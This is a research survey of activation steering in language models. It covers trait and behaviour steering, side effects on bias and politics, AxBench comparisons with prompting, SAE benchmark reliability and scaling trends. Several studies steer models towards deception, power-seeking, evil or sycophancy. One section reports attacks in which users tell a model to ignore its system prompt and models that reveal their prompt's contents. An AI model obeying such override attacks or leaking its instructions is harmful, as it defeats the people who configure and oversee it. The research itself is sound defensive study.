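Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They built the vectors the same way as persona vectors, added them at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100 for the intended trait. The last column gives the scores when they simply asked the model for the behaviour, which shows the model was capable of it.

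| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Steered | Asked in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception, power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak also tried formatting habits, with mixed results. Double spacing responded well to steering and capital letters often did not.

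Their explanation is that a vector can change a disposition, such as how anxious the model sounds, but can't supply the facts and vocabulary that a convincing Marie Curie needs. Llama must already have had most of those facts, since it did well when asked. The vector evidently failed to make the model use them.

The ranking in the table is uncertain, because Bas and Novak report a different one when they describe their search over steering strengths. There, stock characters and formatting habits have the highest peak scores, while personality and misaligned behaviour score lower. Only the poor result for public figures is the same in both rankings. The steered answers also scored poorly on other measures, averaging 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. As steering strength increased, the trait score rose and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

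Bas and Novak found no relation between steering success and the separation of the positive and negative examples (correlation −0.05). This may not contradict Braun and colleagues, because the two studies measured separation differently. Braun and colleagues divided the gap between the groups by the spread within them, so a large gap produced a low score if the groups overlapped. Bas and Novak used the gap alone, and in one passage they describe it as a gap in trait scores rather than activations.

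Steering also gets steadily worse as the target becomes more specific, according to *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which compares targets at different levels of specificity in areas such as personality and features of language.

### Changes to the prompt

A vector is more useful if it also works on prompts worded differently from those used to build it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this for function vectors on 12 simple word tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "Antonym relation: X maps to" for antonyms. Nadaf built a vector from each template and tried it on the other seven, which gave 4,032 pairs across all tasks and models. The table shows accuracy for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

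| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurals | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Antonyms | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capital cities | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Most vectors worked almost as well when the prompt template was reworded. Whether the new template had the same style as the old one, for example whether both were questions, made no measurable difference. Vectors that failed on other templates had usually worked poorly on their own template too.

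Similar vectors did not transfer better than dissimilar ones. After Nadaf controlled for the task, the cosine between the vectors from two templates explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in transfer. Braun and colleagues had found a similar result in Llama 2, where vectors for one behaviour built from different prompt types had cosines as low as 0.07 but performed about equally well.

These results look much better than those for behaviours, but the tests were easier. Each task has a short correct answer, and the accuracies come from the best layer and strength. Nadaf measured accuracy over a whole set of words, so a vector could make some answers less likely without lowering the score.

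Tan and colleagues made a larger change by adding instructions to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer without these instructions were mostly easy to steer with them, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, though the effects were smaller on average. Vectors also transferred somewhat less well between prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under each. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it would not normally do.

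### Several vectors at once

Adding one vector to make a model honest and another to make it brief can fail if the two vectors are nearly the same. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 values that an employer might want a model to follow, such as confidentiality, integrity and innovation. It used three models of 3.8 to 7 billion parameters and a set of workplace dilemmas, most of which involved several values.

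The first set of vectors came from pairs of responses. For each dilemma, the model wrote one response that followed all the relevant values and one that violated them all. The vector for each value, such as confidentiality, was the average difference between the two responses over the dilemmas involving that value. The vectors had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 with one another. They mostly represented compliance in general, because the same responses were used for several values.

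Reweighting vectors that point in similar directions changes the direction of their sum very little. For example, (1, 0) and (0.94, 0.34) have a cosine of 0.94 and are 20 degrees apart, so any sum of the two with positive weights lies within those 20 degrees.

Mittal and colleagues then tried to isolate each value. The model answered each dilemma twice, once with all the relevant values listed in the prompt and once with one left out. They kept a pair of answers only if the second no longer complied with the omitted value and both complied with at least half of the others. The average size of the cosines fell to about 0.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B, and to 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini.

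The new vectors still did not control the values separately. Mittal and colleagues steered with one vector at a time and divided the change in the intended value by the average size of the changes in the others. A ratio above 1 means the intended value changed more than the others did on average. The ratios were 0.45 for Phi, −0.14 for Mistral and −0.53 for Qwen, so compliance with the intended value fell in Mistral and Qwen. The test used only 16 dilemmas per value, but the result is consistent with Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's finding that nearly perpendicular directions can still interact.

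Workplace values are hard to combine because they overlap in meaning. Mittal and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply adding vectors could combine a few targets that are more distinct, such as the format and length of an answer. They also cite a 2024 comparison by van der Weij and colleagues, in which adding each vector at a different layer of Llama 2 7B Chat looked more promising than adding them all at one layer.

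### From multiple choice to free text

A multiple-choice test can't show whether a steered model still writes well or keeps to the facts. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, had 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarise chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They computed each difference of means from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, then steered at strengths from −5 to 5. These are the average scores for news summaries by the Llama model with 1 billion parameters:

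| Property | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on a chosen topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Topic and sentiment shifted steadily as the steering strength increased. The vector for simpler language made summaries easier to read up to a strength of 1, but at 2 they became harder to read again. Toxicity hardly changed until the text began to break down, probably because the models had been trained to avoid toxic language.

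Stronger steering damaged the summaries in two stages. First, the models invented facts that suited the steering. A vector for positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the article, and the negative one added grim details. Steering towards simpler or more complex language caused fewer inventions, presumably because a text can be simplified without changing what happened. At still higher strengths, usually above 2, the models repeated words associated with the vector.

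The invented facts are a more serious problem for a user than the repetition, since a fluent summary with a false detail looks like a good one. The study doesn't establish how common they are, because it identified them by reading examples and used automatic scores to measure overall quality.

The researchers also tried turning off the steering vector at any token whose activation was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the steering.

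### Anthropic's study of 29 features

Steering can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection with the target. The best-known study of these off-target effects is from October 2024, when Anthropic tested 29 SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers chose features related to social bias and politics, and added each one's direction at strengths from −20 to 20.

Durmus et al. (2024) first looked for a usable range of steering strengths. Accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. They were surprised that the range was about the same for all 29 features. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* illustrates the effect of increasing the strength with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". When asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" without steering, the model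 gave several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a strength of 5, it used "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it wrote about schoolteachers instead of completing the sentence.

Within the usable range, the researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about nine characteristics, including age, religion and disability. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, so the feature's label was again a poor guide to its effect. The same change increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature is not especially active on texts about age.

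The political features had similar effects. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6. A feature about immigrants taking jobs changed the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. Raising a feature for left-wing ideologies reduced anti-abortion answers by 47 points and anti-immigration answers by 25.

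Some of this spillover may come from associations in the model rather than from steering itself. Durmus and colleagues found that prompts could cause it too. When a prompt gave the model generally anti-abortion views, it chose anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% for generally pro-abortion-rights views. Anti-abortion and anti-immigration opinions probably appear together in much of the text a model learns from. The pattern was not perfect, since a prompt with strongly pro-abortion-rights views led to anti-immigration answers 41% of the time.

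The most encouraging result came from two features, one for neutrality and impartiality and one for multiple perspectives. Turning up either one tended to reduce the bias scores for all nine characteristics. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature slightly reduced accuracy.

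Anthropic called its results mixed. The researchers tested 29 features out of millions, using only multiple-choice questions and ten sampled answers to each. They also applied the steering to the user's question as well as the model's answer, which may have changed how the model interpreted the question.

### Newer measurements of off-target effects

Later benchmarks cover more behaviours and use open models, though they still include Gemma 2 from 2024. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Some of their vectors were meant to reduce bias and others to reduce hallucination. After steering, they measured the change in everything that the vector was not meant to affect and combined the changes as

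√(average of the squared changes)

Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling. If three scores change by +0.10, −0.10 and 0, the plain average is 0, but this measure gives 0.08.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, were among the most affected, along with moral and political judgements. Average changes in these two groups exceeded 10 percentage points in Llama and were about 5 in the other models, while changes in reasoning stayed below 2. Anthropic had used tests of knowledge to set its range of usable steering strengths, and bias scores changed well within that range. A researcher who tests only knowledge and reasoning could easily miss a vector's side effects.

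The direction of a side effect also depended on the model. Vectors meant to reduce one kind of hallucination, in which an answer contradicts the supplied text, moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. The largest shifts in the benchmark were 28% to the left and 25% to the right. Vectors meant to reduce bias had little effect on it, but they changed hallucination rates in Gemma and Qwen. Siu and colleagues also found that editing activations can weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the edit has another purpose.

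Rejecting combinations of layer and strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much reduced the side effects. Without this filter, the side effects of some vectors more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the kind the vector was meant for also helped in most cases. It worked poorly for bias, because questions about bias looked so much like ordinary prompts that the vector was often active when it should not have been.

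Siu and colleagues suggest superposition, in which features have overlapping directions, as a possible cause. If overlap were the only cause, vectors with similar directions should have similar effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested this across 67 behaviours in three open models, and found that similarity between vectors explained at most 23% of the side effects. Many effects were also asymmetric, so that steering towards one behaviour strengthened a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. The cosine between two vectors can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both orders. The summaries showed a milder asymmetry in Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model, where steering towards toxicity made the sentiment more negative but steering the sentiment hardly changed toxicity.

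The same paper reports that a different method can rank side effects in advance and predict their direction. Researchers could use these predictions to choose which behaviours to test. They would still need to compare the steering vector with others of the same length, particularly as unrelated vectors have shifted the behaviour of large models too.

The newest benchmark, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), compares the side effects of a much wider range of methods. It tested 23, including some that use prompts or fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Its 15 measures cover the intended concept, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and several other properties. As the strength increased, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. Trained vectors usually balanced the two better than differences of means or SAE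 features did.

Weak steering sometimes improved the scores for other properties, but reversing the vector removed these gains or turned them into losses. The gains probably came from a link between the steered concept and the property that improved, because a general effect of small disturbances would not depend on the vector's direction.

Yang and colleagues also tested vectors built from English text on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows some of the results for the 2-billion-parameter model, with English first and the average for the other languages second. All three scores run from 0 to 2. PSR, a method from Heyman and Vandeputte, trains a vector and adjusts its strength for each token, here at every layer.

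| Method | Gain in intended concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.56 | 0.21 / 0.40 |
| RePS | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 |
| PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

The intended concept appeared about as strongly in the other languages as in English. However, the answers strayed further from the question, and for every method in the table except PSR they also lost more fluency. A test of the vector in another language that measured only the concept would miss both changes.

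## Does steering work as well as prompting or fine-tuning?

Steering usually works less well than a good prompt on small models. Prompting tends to produce more of the wanted behaviour and damage the rest of the answer less, although the best trained steering methods now beat it on *AxBench*, the field's main benchmark. Wu, Arora and colleagues built *AxBench* in 2025 to test prompting, fine-tuning and steering on the same concepts, because earlier comparisons had covered only a few methods on small tasks.

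### How AxBench scores an answer

The benchmark uses two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, Wu, Arora and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. Methods that need training data got 144 examples per concept. Half were GPT-4o-mini's answers to instructions, written to include the concept. The other half were the Gemma model's ordinary answers to other instructions.

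To test steering, the researchers gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept, chosen without regard to the concept. A good answer does what the instruction asks and also brings the concept in. A judge model gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three things: how well the answer includes the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

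score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any of the three is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples scored in this way. They steered Gemma 2 9B towards alcohol and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about drinking too much. The judge gave the answer 1 for fluency, 2 for the concept and 2 for the instruction, so it scored 3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. When they steered the model towards China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it recommended Beijing. That answer got 1 for fluency, 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0, while its ordinary average would have been 1.

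Wu, Arora and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method and concept, picked the one that scored best on five of the ten instructions, and reported its score on the other five. They did not tune the prompts this way. A language model wrote one prompt per concept, and the researchers put it in front of each instruction.

| Model and layer | Prompting | LoReFT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference of means | SAE feature |
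|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.701 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.777 | – | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.764 | – | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

Wu, Arora and colleagues tested full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts, to save computation. They group LoReFT with fine-tuning, though it could as easily count as steering, because it trains small edits to the activations of the prompt's tokens. ReFT-r1, which trains one vector for both detection and steering, worked nearly as well as prompting only at the earlier layer of the smaller model.

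The methods rank in a different order when the task is to detect a concept in a text. Each score below is the probability that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
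| SAE feature chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The two SAE rows show that better detection doesn't necessarily mean better steering. When the researchers used the training examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but steering got slightly worse.

*AxBench* measures a rather odd skill, bringing an unrelated topic into an answer. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, a later benchmark paper, points out that the concepts are often very fine-grained and that the test instructions were not designed to suit them. The comparison also puts SAEs at a particular disadvantage. If Neuronpedia mislabels a feature, a prompt built from the label still produces the concept the judge scores, but steering with the feature produces something else. Wu, Arora and colleagues accept that poor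 labels explain part of the SAEs' low scores.

### Better labels for SAE features

Jørgensen and Hansen tested how much better SAEs steer with better labels. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature of Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and found the tag that this share predicted best. They kept the 50 best matches and clamped each feature while the model answered, choosing a separate strength for each one.

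With labels from several of the forums, the features scored about the same as *AxBench* reports for LoRA, but still below prompting. They nearly matched prompting on the concept score alone, so most of the gap came from answers that were less fluent or less relevant.

Simpler labels probably explain part of the gain, since prompting also scored higher with the Stack Exchange tags than with Neuronpedia's labels. Feature selection explains another part. *AxBench* sampled its features at random, and the features that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia labels.

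The other changes seem to matter less. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features, while *AxBench* added each feature's direction. But when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with Neuronpedia's labels, their scores were largely consistent with *AxBench*'s, so clamping is unlikely to be the main cause. Using SAEs with fewer active features made little difference, and filtering features by their effect on the output helped only modestly. Jørgensen and Hansen write that *AxBench* used one strength for all features, but *AxBench* reports choosing it separately for each concept.

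The match with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts and might also have scored higher on the simpler tags. The method also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well, and Jørgensen and Hansen call their work a partial rebuttal.

They also found mistakes by the judge. When a feature tagged "training" was turned up, the model drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. With a "cavalry" feature turned up, the model rewrote "The chicken is ready to eat" as a sentence about a horse, which also got 0. Errors like these would lower the score of any method that expresses a concept indirectly.

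### Can researchers tell a good SAE from a bad one?

Better sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might improve steering, but researchers first need a way to recognise them. Chanin (2026) audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for rating SAEs, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit doesn't affect the comparison with prompting, because SAEBench is separate from *AxBench*.

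Chanin ran the tests repeatedly on the same SAE, tracked their scores as new SAEs trained, and ran some of them on artificial data whose true features are known. Two tests failed badly. One, spurious correlation removal, is based on the SHIFT method that Marks and colleagues used to remove gender from a classifier of professions. On this test, a perfect dictionary built from the true features ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Scores on the other test, targeted probe perturbation, had almost no correlation with dictionary quality at the test's usual setting. When the tests removed 500 features at once, scores on both fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse.

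The most reliable test trains simple classifiers on a few SAE features at a time, using 113 datasets instead of the five in an older version. Even this test distinguished similar SAEs poorly. On several other measures, training four SAE designs from three random starting points produced a different winner each time. A researcher who trained each design once could easily pick the wrong one, and small real improvements could go unnoticed. Chanin also cites a 2025 report that a Google DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority after disappointing results.

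### Later methods narrow the gap

Trained vectors have improved much faster on *AxBench*. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained single vectors with their preference method, RePS, and these beat prompting at layer 10 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They did worse than prompting at the other three Gemma 2 layers, and clearly worse on Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. HyperSteer, also from 2025, slightly beat prompting by training a separate network to turn a written description of a concept into a steering vector.

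Heyman and Vandeputte built their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), by studying what a prompt does inside the model. They ran models on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas a constant steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. PSR therefore calculates a strength for each token:

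new activation = h + α × max(0, h · w + b) × v

If h · w + b is 3 at one token and −2 at the next, PSR adds 3αv at the first token and nothing at the second. The most successful version trains v, w and b at every layer to make the edited activations as close as possible to the prompted ones.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS, one vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
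| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.618 | 0.900 |
| PSR, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The one-layer row gives the better of two training objectives for each model. Adjusting the strength for each token does not always help. On the larger model, Heyman and Vandeputte trained a constant vector at one layer to imitate the prompted activations, and it reached 0.903, as good as PSR at one layer.

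They also compared PSR with prompting on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), using steering strengths that kept the answers as coherent as prompted ones. PSR applied at every layer scored 83.9 out of 100 for these traits in Qwen2.5-7B, against 71.6 for prompting, and led by about one point in two Llama models. Steering with differences of means scored only 29 to 35. Many papers still use that method, so their results understate what steering can now do.

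PSR leads on *AxBench* because its answers express the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant. Yang and colleagues measured this trade-off directly. The table shows changes in score from the unsteered Gemma 2 2B on English prompts, on scales of 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
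| Same prompt template for every concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| PSR, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Yang and colleagues then averaged the losses on their eleven measures of side effects. In both Gemma 2 models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall. The average weights every measure equally, but some methods did better than prompting on individual measures, so someone who cares only about mathematics, say, might rank the methods differently.

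The methods also differ in how much training data they need. Differences of means and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their effect with only a few examples, while PSR and LoRA needed more. The prompt written for each concept needs no training examples.

### Prompting and steering together

A developer can also use both methods at once. Heyman and Vandeputte tried this on twelve kinds of formatting instruction, such as "Include two sections". The table gives the percentage of answers in the right format. The constant vector and PSR are trained versions that edit one layer.

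| Model | Neither | Vector only | Prompt only | Prompt + vector | Prompt + PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 11.9 | 11.6 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 89.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 74.2 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 19.0 | 61.8 | 77.6 | 85.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 13.4 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 93.1 |

In three of the models, the constant vector did almost nothing by itself but still added about 6 or 7 points when combined with the prompt. One possible reason is that the vector makes the model more likely to act on details that only the prompt provides. Five of the twelve kinds of instruction include a detail, such as the number of sections, that one vector for the whole category can't convey.

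Adding PSR to the prompt lowered the coherence rating by 0.2 points out of 100 in Gemma 2 9B and by 6 points in Mistral. The results of combining the two are still among the most useful for steering. Nearly every application already uses a prompt, so a method that improves on the prompt may be more useful than one that replaces it.

### Is prompting an unfair baseline?

Developers train chat models extensively to follow instructions but not to respond sensibly to added vectors, so Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting can seem an unfair baseline. Instruction training very probably explains much of prompting's advantage, but testing this properly would require the same comparison on base models.

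The objection doesn't explain the rest of the *AxBench* results. LoRA gets no instruction to mention the concept and learns from the same examples as the steering methods, but it averaged 0.615, against 0.239 for differences of means. Averaged vectors and SAE features would therefore be far behind LoRA even if prompting were left out. *AxBench* also favoured steering by allowing the strength to be chosen from 14 values. And PSR has beaten prompting on the same benchmark, so training on instructions evidently doesn't make prompting impossible to beat.

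The reason prompting works better doesn't matter to someone who only wants a model to behave a certain way, because the developer has already done the training. Wu, the lead author of *AxBench*, argues in *On representation steering* (2025) that researchers should always compare steering with a simple prompt first. Wu also rejects the common claim that steering is worthwhile because it uses few resources. In a 4,096-token conversation, a 100-token prompt uses about 2.5% of the memory that stores the conversation. A steering vector uses about 0.02%, but the saving is small and the vector takes extra work to set up.

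### When steering may be the better choice

Steering has a clearer advantage when a user tries to get the model to break its instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to keep a concept out of a model's answers, either by forbidding it in the system prompt or by applying a RePS vector in reverse. In one test, users' requests invited the concept. In the other, which used 20 strict rules, users told the model to ignore its system prompt. Scores run from 0 to 2.

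| Model | Concept invited: prompt | Concept invited: vector | Prompt attacked: prompt | Prompt attacked: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The system prompt worked better than the vector when users weren't attacking it, but worse when they were. Putting the prompt after the user's message made it even weaker against this attack, but helped against a second attack, which fills the conversation with examples of broken rules. In that position, the prompt did about as well as the vector against the second attack, but the model was also prone to revealing the prompt's contents. Both attacks target written instructions, so they don't show how well the vector would resist a user who searched for wording to defeat it.

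Steering also lets users set the strength of a behaviour with a number. In a prompt, they can ask for "slightly more formal" answers, but they can't specify 1.3 times the present level. Yang and colleagues consider this adjustable strength the main remaining reason to use steering, since it can make a concept appear more strongly than their prompts did. Stronger steering also has larger side effects, so the setting is most useful when a strong effect matters more than the quality of the answer.

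Two other supposed advantages of steering are weaker. A steering vector is easy to remove, unlike full fine-tuning, but so is a prompt. In their survey, Ostermann and colleagues also rated steering as more specific than prompting, meaning that it causes fewer unintended changes, but Yang and colleagues' later measurements suggest the opposite.

The third good use of steering is to test ideas about how a model works. A successful prompt shows that the model can do something, but not which activations were responsible. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage". The damage makes steering less useful in a product, but they still value it in research because researchers can use it to check whether a feature has the effect its label suggests.

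PSR is also a test of this kind, because its formula assumes that a prompt's effect at each layer amounts to pushing activations along one direction, with a strength that can be read from each token's activation. This assumption held up well for sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B. From layer 10 onwards, PSR matched the activations produced by a sycophancy prompt more closely than differently worded sycophancy prompts did. For several formatting instructions, training barely brought PSR's activations closer to those the prompt produced. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that one direction is not enough to capture what those prompts do.

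## Does steering get easier or harder as models grow?

Most comparisons of steering with prompting use models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest models in use. Steering might get harder as models grow, because a larger model has more layers after the edit, and these could weaken its effect. It might also get easier, because a larger model may represent concepts more clearly, which would make a good direction easier to find. Published results conflict, partly because researchers set the steering strength and measured its effect in different ways.

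### Llama 2 and Pythia

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues applied contrastive activation addition (CAA) to the chat-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tested one behaviour, refusal, with multiple-choice questions. They steered at every layer in turn, took the largest change in the probability of the intended answer, and fitted a curve to the results:

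peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase in size lowers the value by only about 0.01.

The curve has little value as a scaling law. It has three adjustable constants and the researchers fitted it to three sizes, so no data are left to test it. It also gives a probability change of 1.66 for a model with 1 billion parameters, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

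Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the steering vector with more computation. The effect peaked for edits made about 40% of the way through the layers, which leaves about 19 later layers in the 7-billion-parameter model and 48 in the largest. That fits their suggestion, which they did not test.

Billa found the opposite trend in five Pythia models, using 23 pairs of words such as "solid" and "liquid". The effect in the table is the average rise in the probability of the target word.

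| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable, of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average measured effect | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The top row shows how many concepts were predicted to be steerable, not how many were successfully steered. Billa counted a concept as steerable if the logit lens, which applies the final scoring step to an earlier layer, ranked the right answer first on more than 10% of the prompts at its best layer. The measured effect was more than three times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest, but it did not rise steadily with size. The 410-million-parameter model did as well as the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

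The count might also rise because larger models can complete more of the prompts correctly. In Gemma 2 2B, the lens rarely found the right answer on prompts that the model got wrong. A small Pythia model that can't complete a sentence about liquids would therefore fail the test no matter how it responded to steering.

### Method, behaviour or measure?

Both studies used difference-of-means vectors and searched the layers, so the type of vector can't explain why they disagree. But they tested very different behaviours, and Bas and Novak found that the choice of behaviour has a large effect even within one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

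Some of these differences between concepts hold across models. Billa found that lens accuracy in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted which concepts would steer well in Llama 3.1 8B, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A trend measured on one behaviour, such as refusal, may therefore not apply to others.

How steering is measured also matters, because a change in probability depends on where the model starts. For example, a vector that raises the logit difference between two answers by 0.41 would move a model from 50% to 60% on the intended answer, but would move one that started at 90% only to 93%. If larger models start closer to 0% or 100%, the same change in logits will look smaller in them. Ali and colleagues found a much larger effect in one direction than the other at all three sizes. They suspect that preference training had already moved the models most of the way towards refusal.

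Edit strength is harder to compare across model sizes because the same vector has less effect on a longer activation. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) showed in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* how much this can distort a comparison. They tested 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, focusing on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion.

They first used a common recipe, which adds the raw difference of means at a fixed layer and strength and measures the probability of the intended word's first token. With this recipe, steering seemed to get steadily easier as models grew. But the vector's length varied across models from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no consistent pattern, so some models received a relatively larger push than others.

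Wu, Zhao and Chen then changed the edit to

new activation = h + c × (length of h) × d

where d has length 1, so c sets the push as a fraction of the activation's length. They also stopped fixing the layer and strength by hand. For 24 concepts, they chose the combination that worked best on three quarters of the concepts and scored it on the rest. A concept passed if its vector favoured the intended word over a control word (Paris over Tokyo, for example), the control word's vector did the reverse, and random vectors did neither.

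| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts that passed, layer and strength fixed by hand | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Concepts that passed, layer and strength chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Average effect with the chosen settings | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The effect in the last row is the change in the log probability of the intended words relative to the control words. With settings fixed by hand, steering seems to collapse in the larger models. With settings chosen using other concepts, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. A moderate increase is therefore possible, but even the top of the interval would add only about 3.3 between the smallest and largest models, less than the differences between some neighbouring sizes. Within the 8-billion-parameter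 model, the average effect ranged from 7.5 for abstract ideas to 20.4 for objects.

Correcting any one of three choices (raw units, the first-token measure or fixed settings) removed the apparent rise. Wu, Zhao and Chen argue that an uncorrected recipe can just as easily produce a decline, and they cite the Llama 2 result when making this point. Ali and colleagues scaled each vector to the typical length of the differences rather than of the activations, so their three models may also have been steered with unequal strength. The published figures don't show whether this caused the decline.

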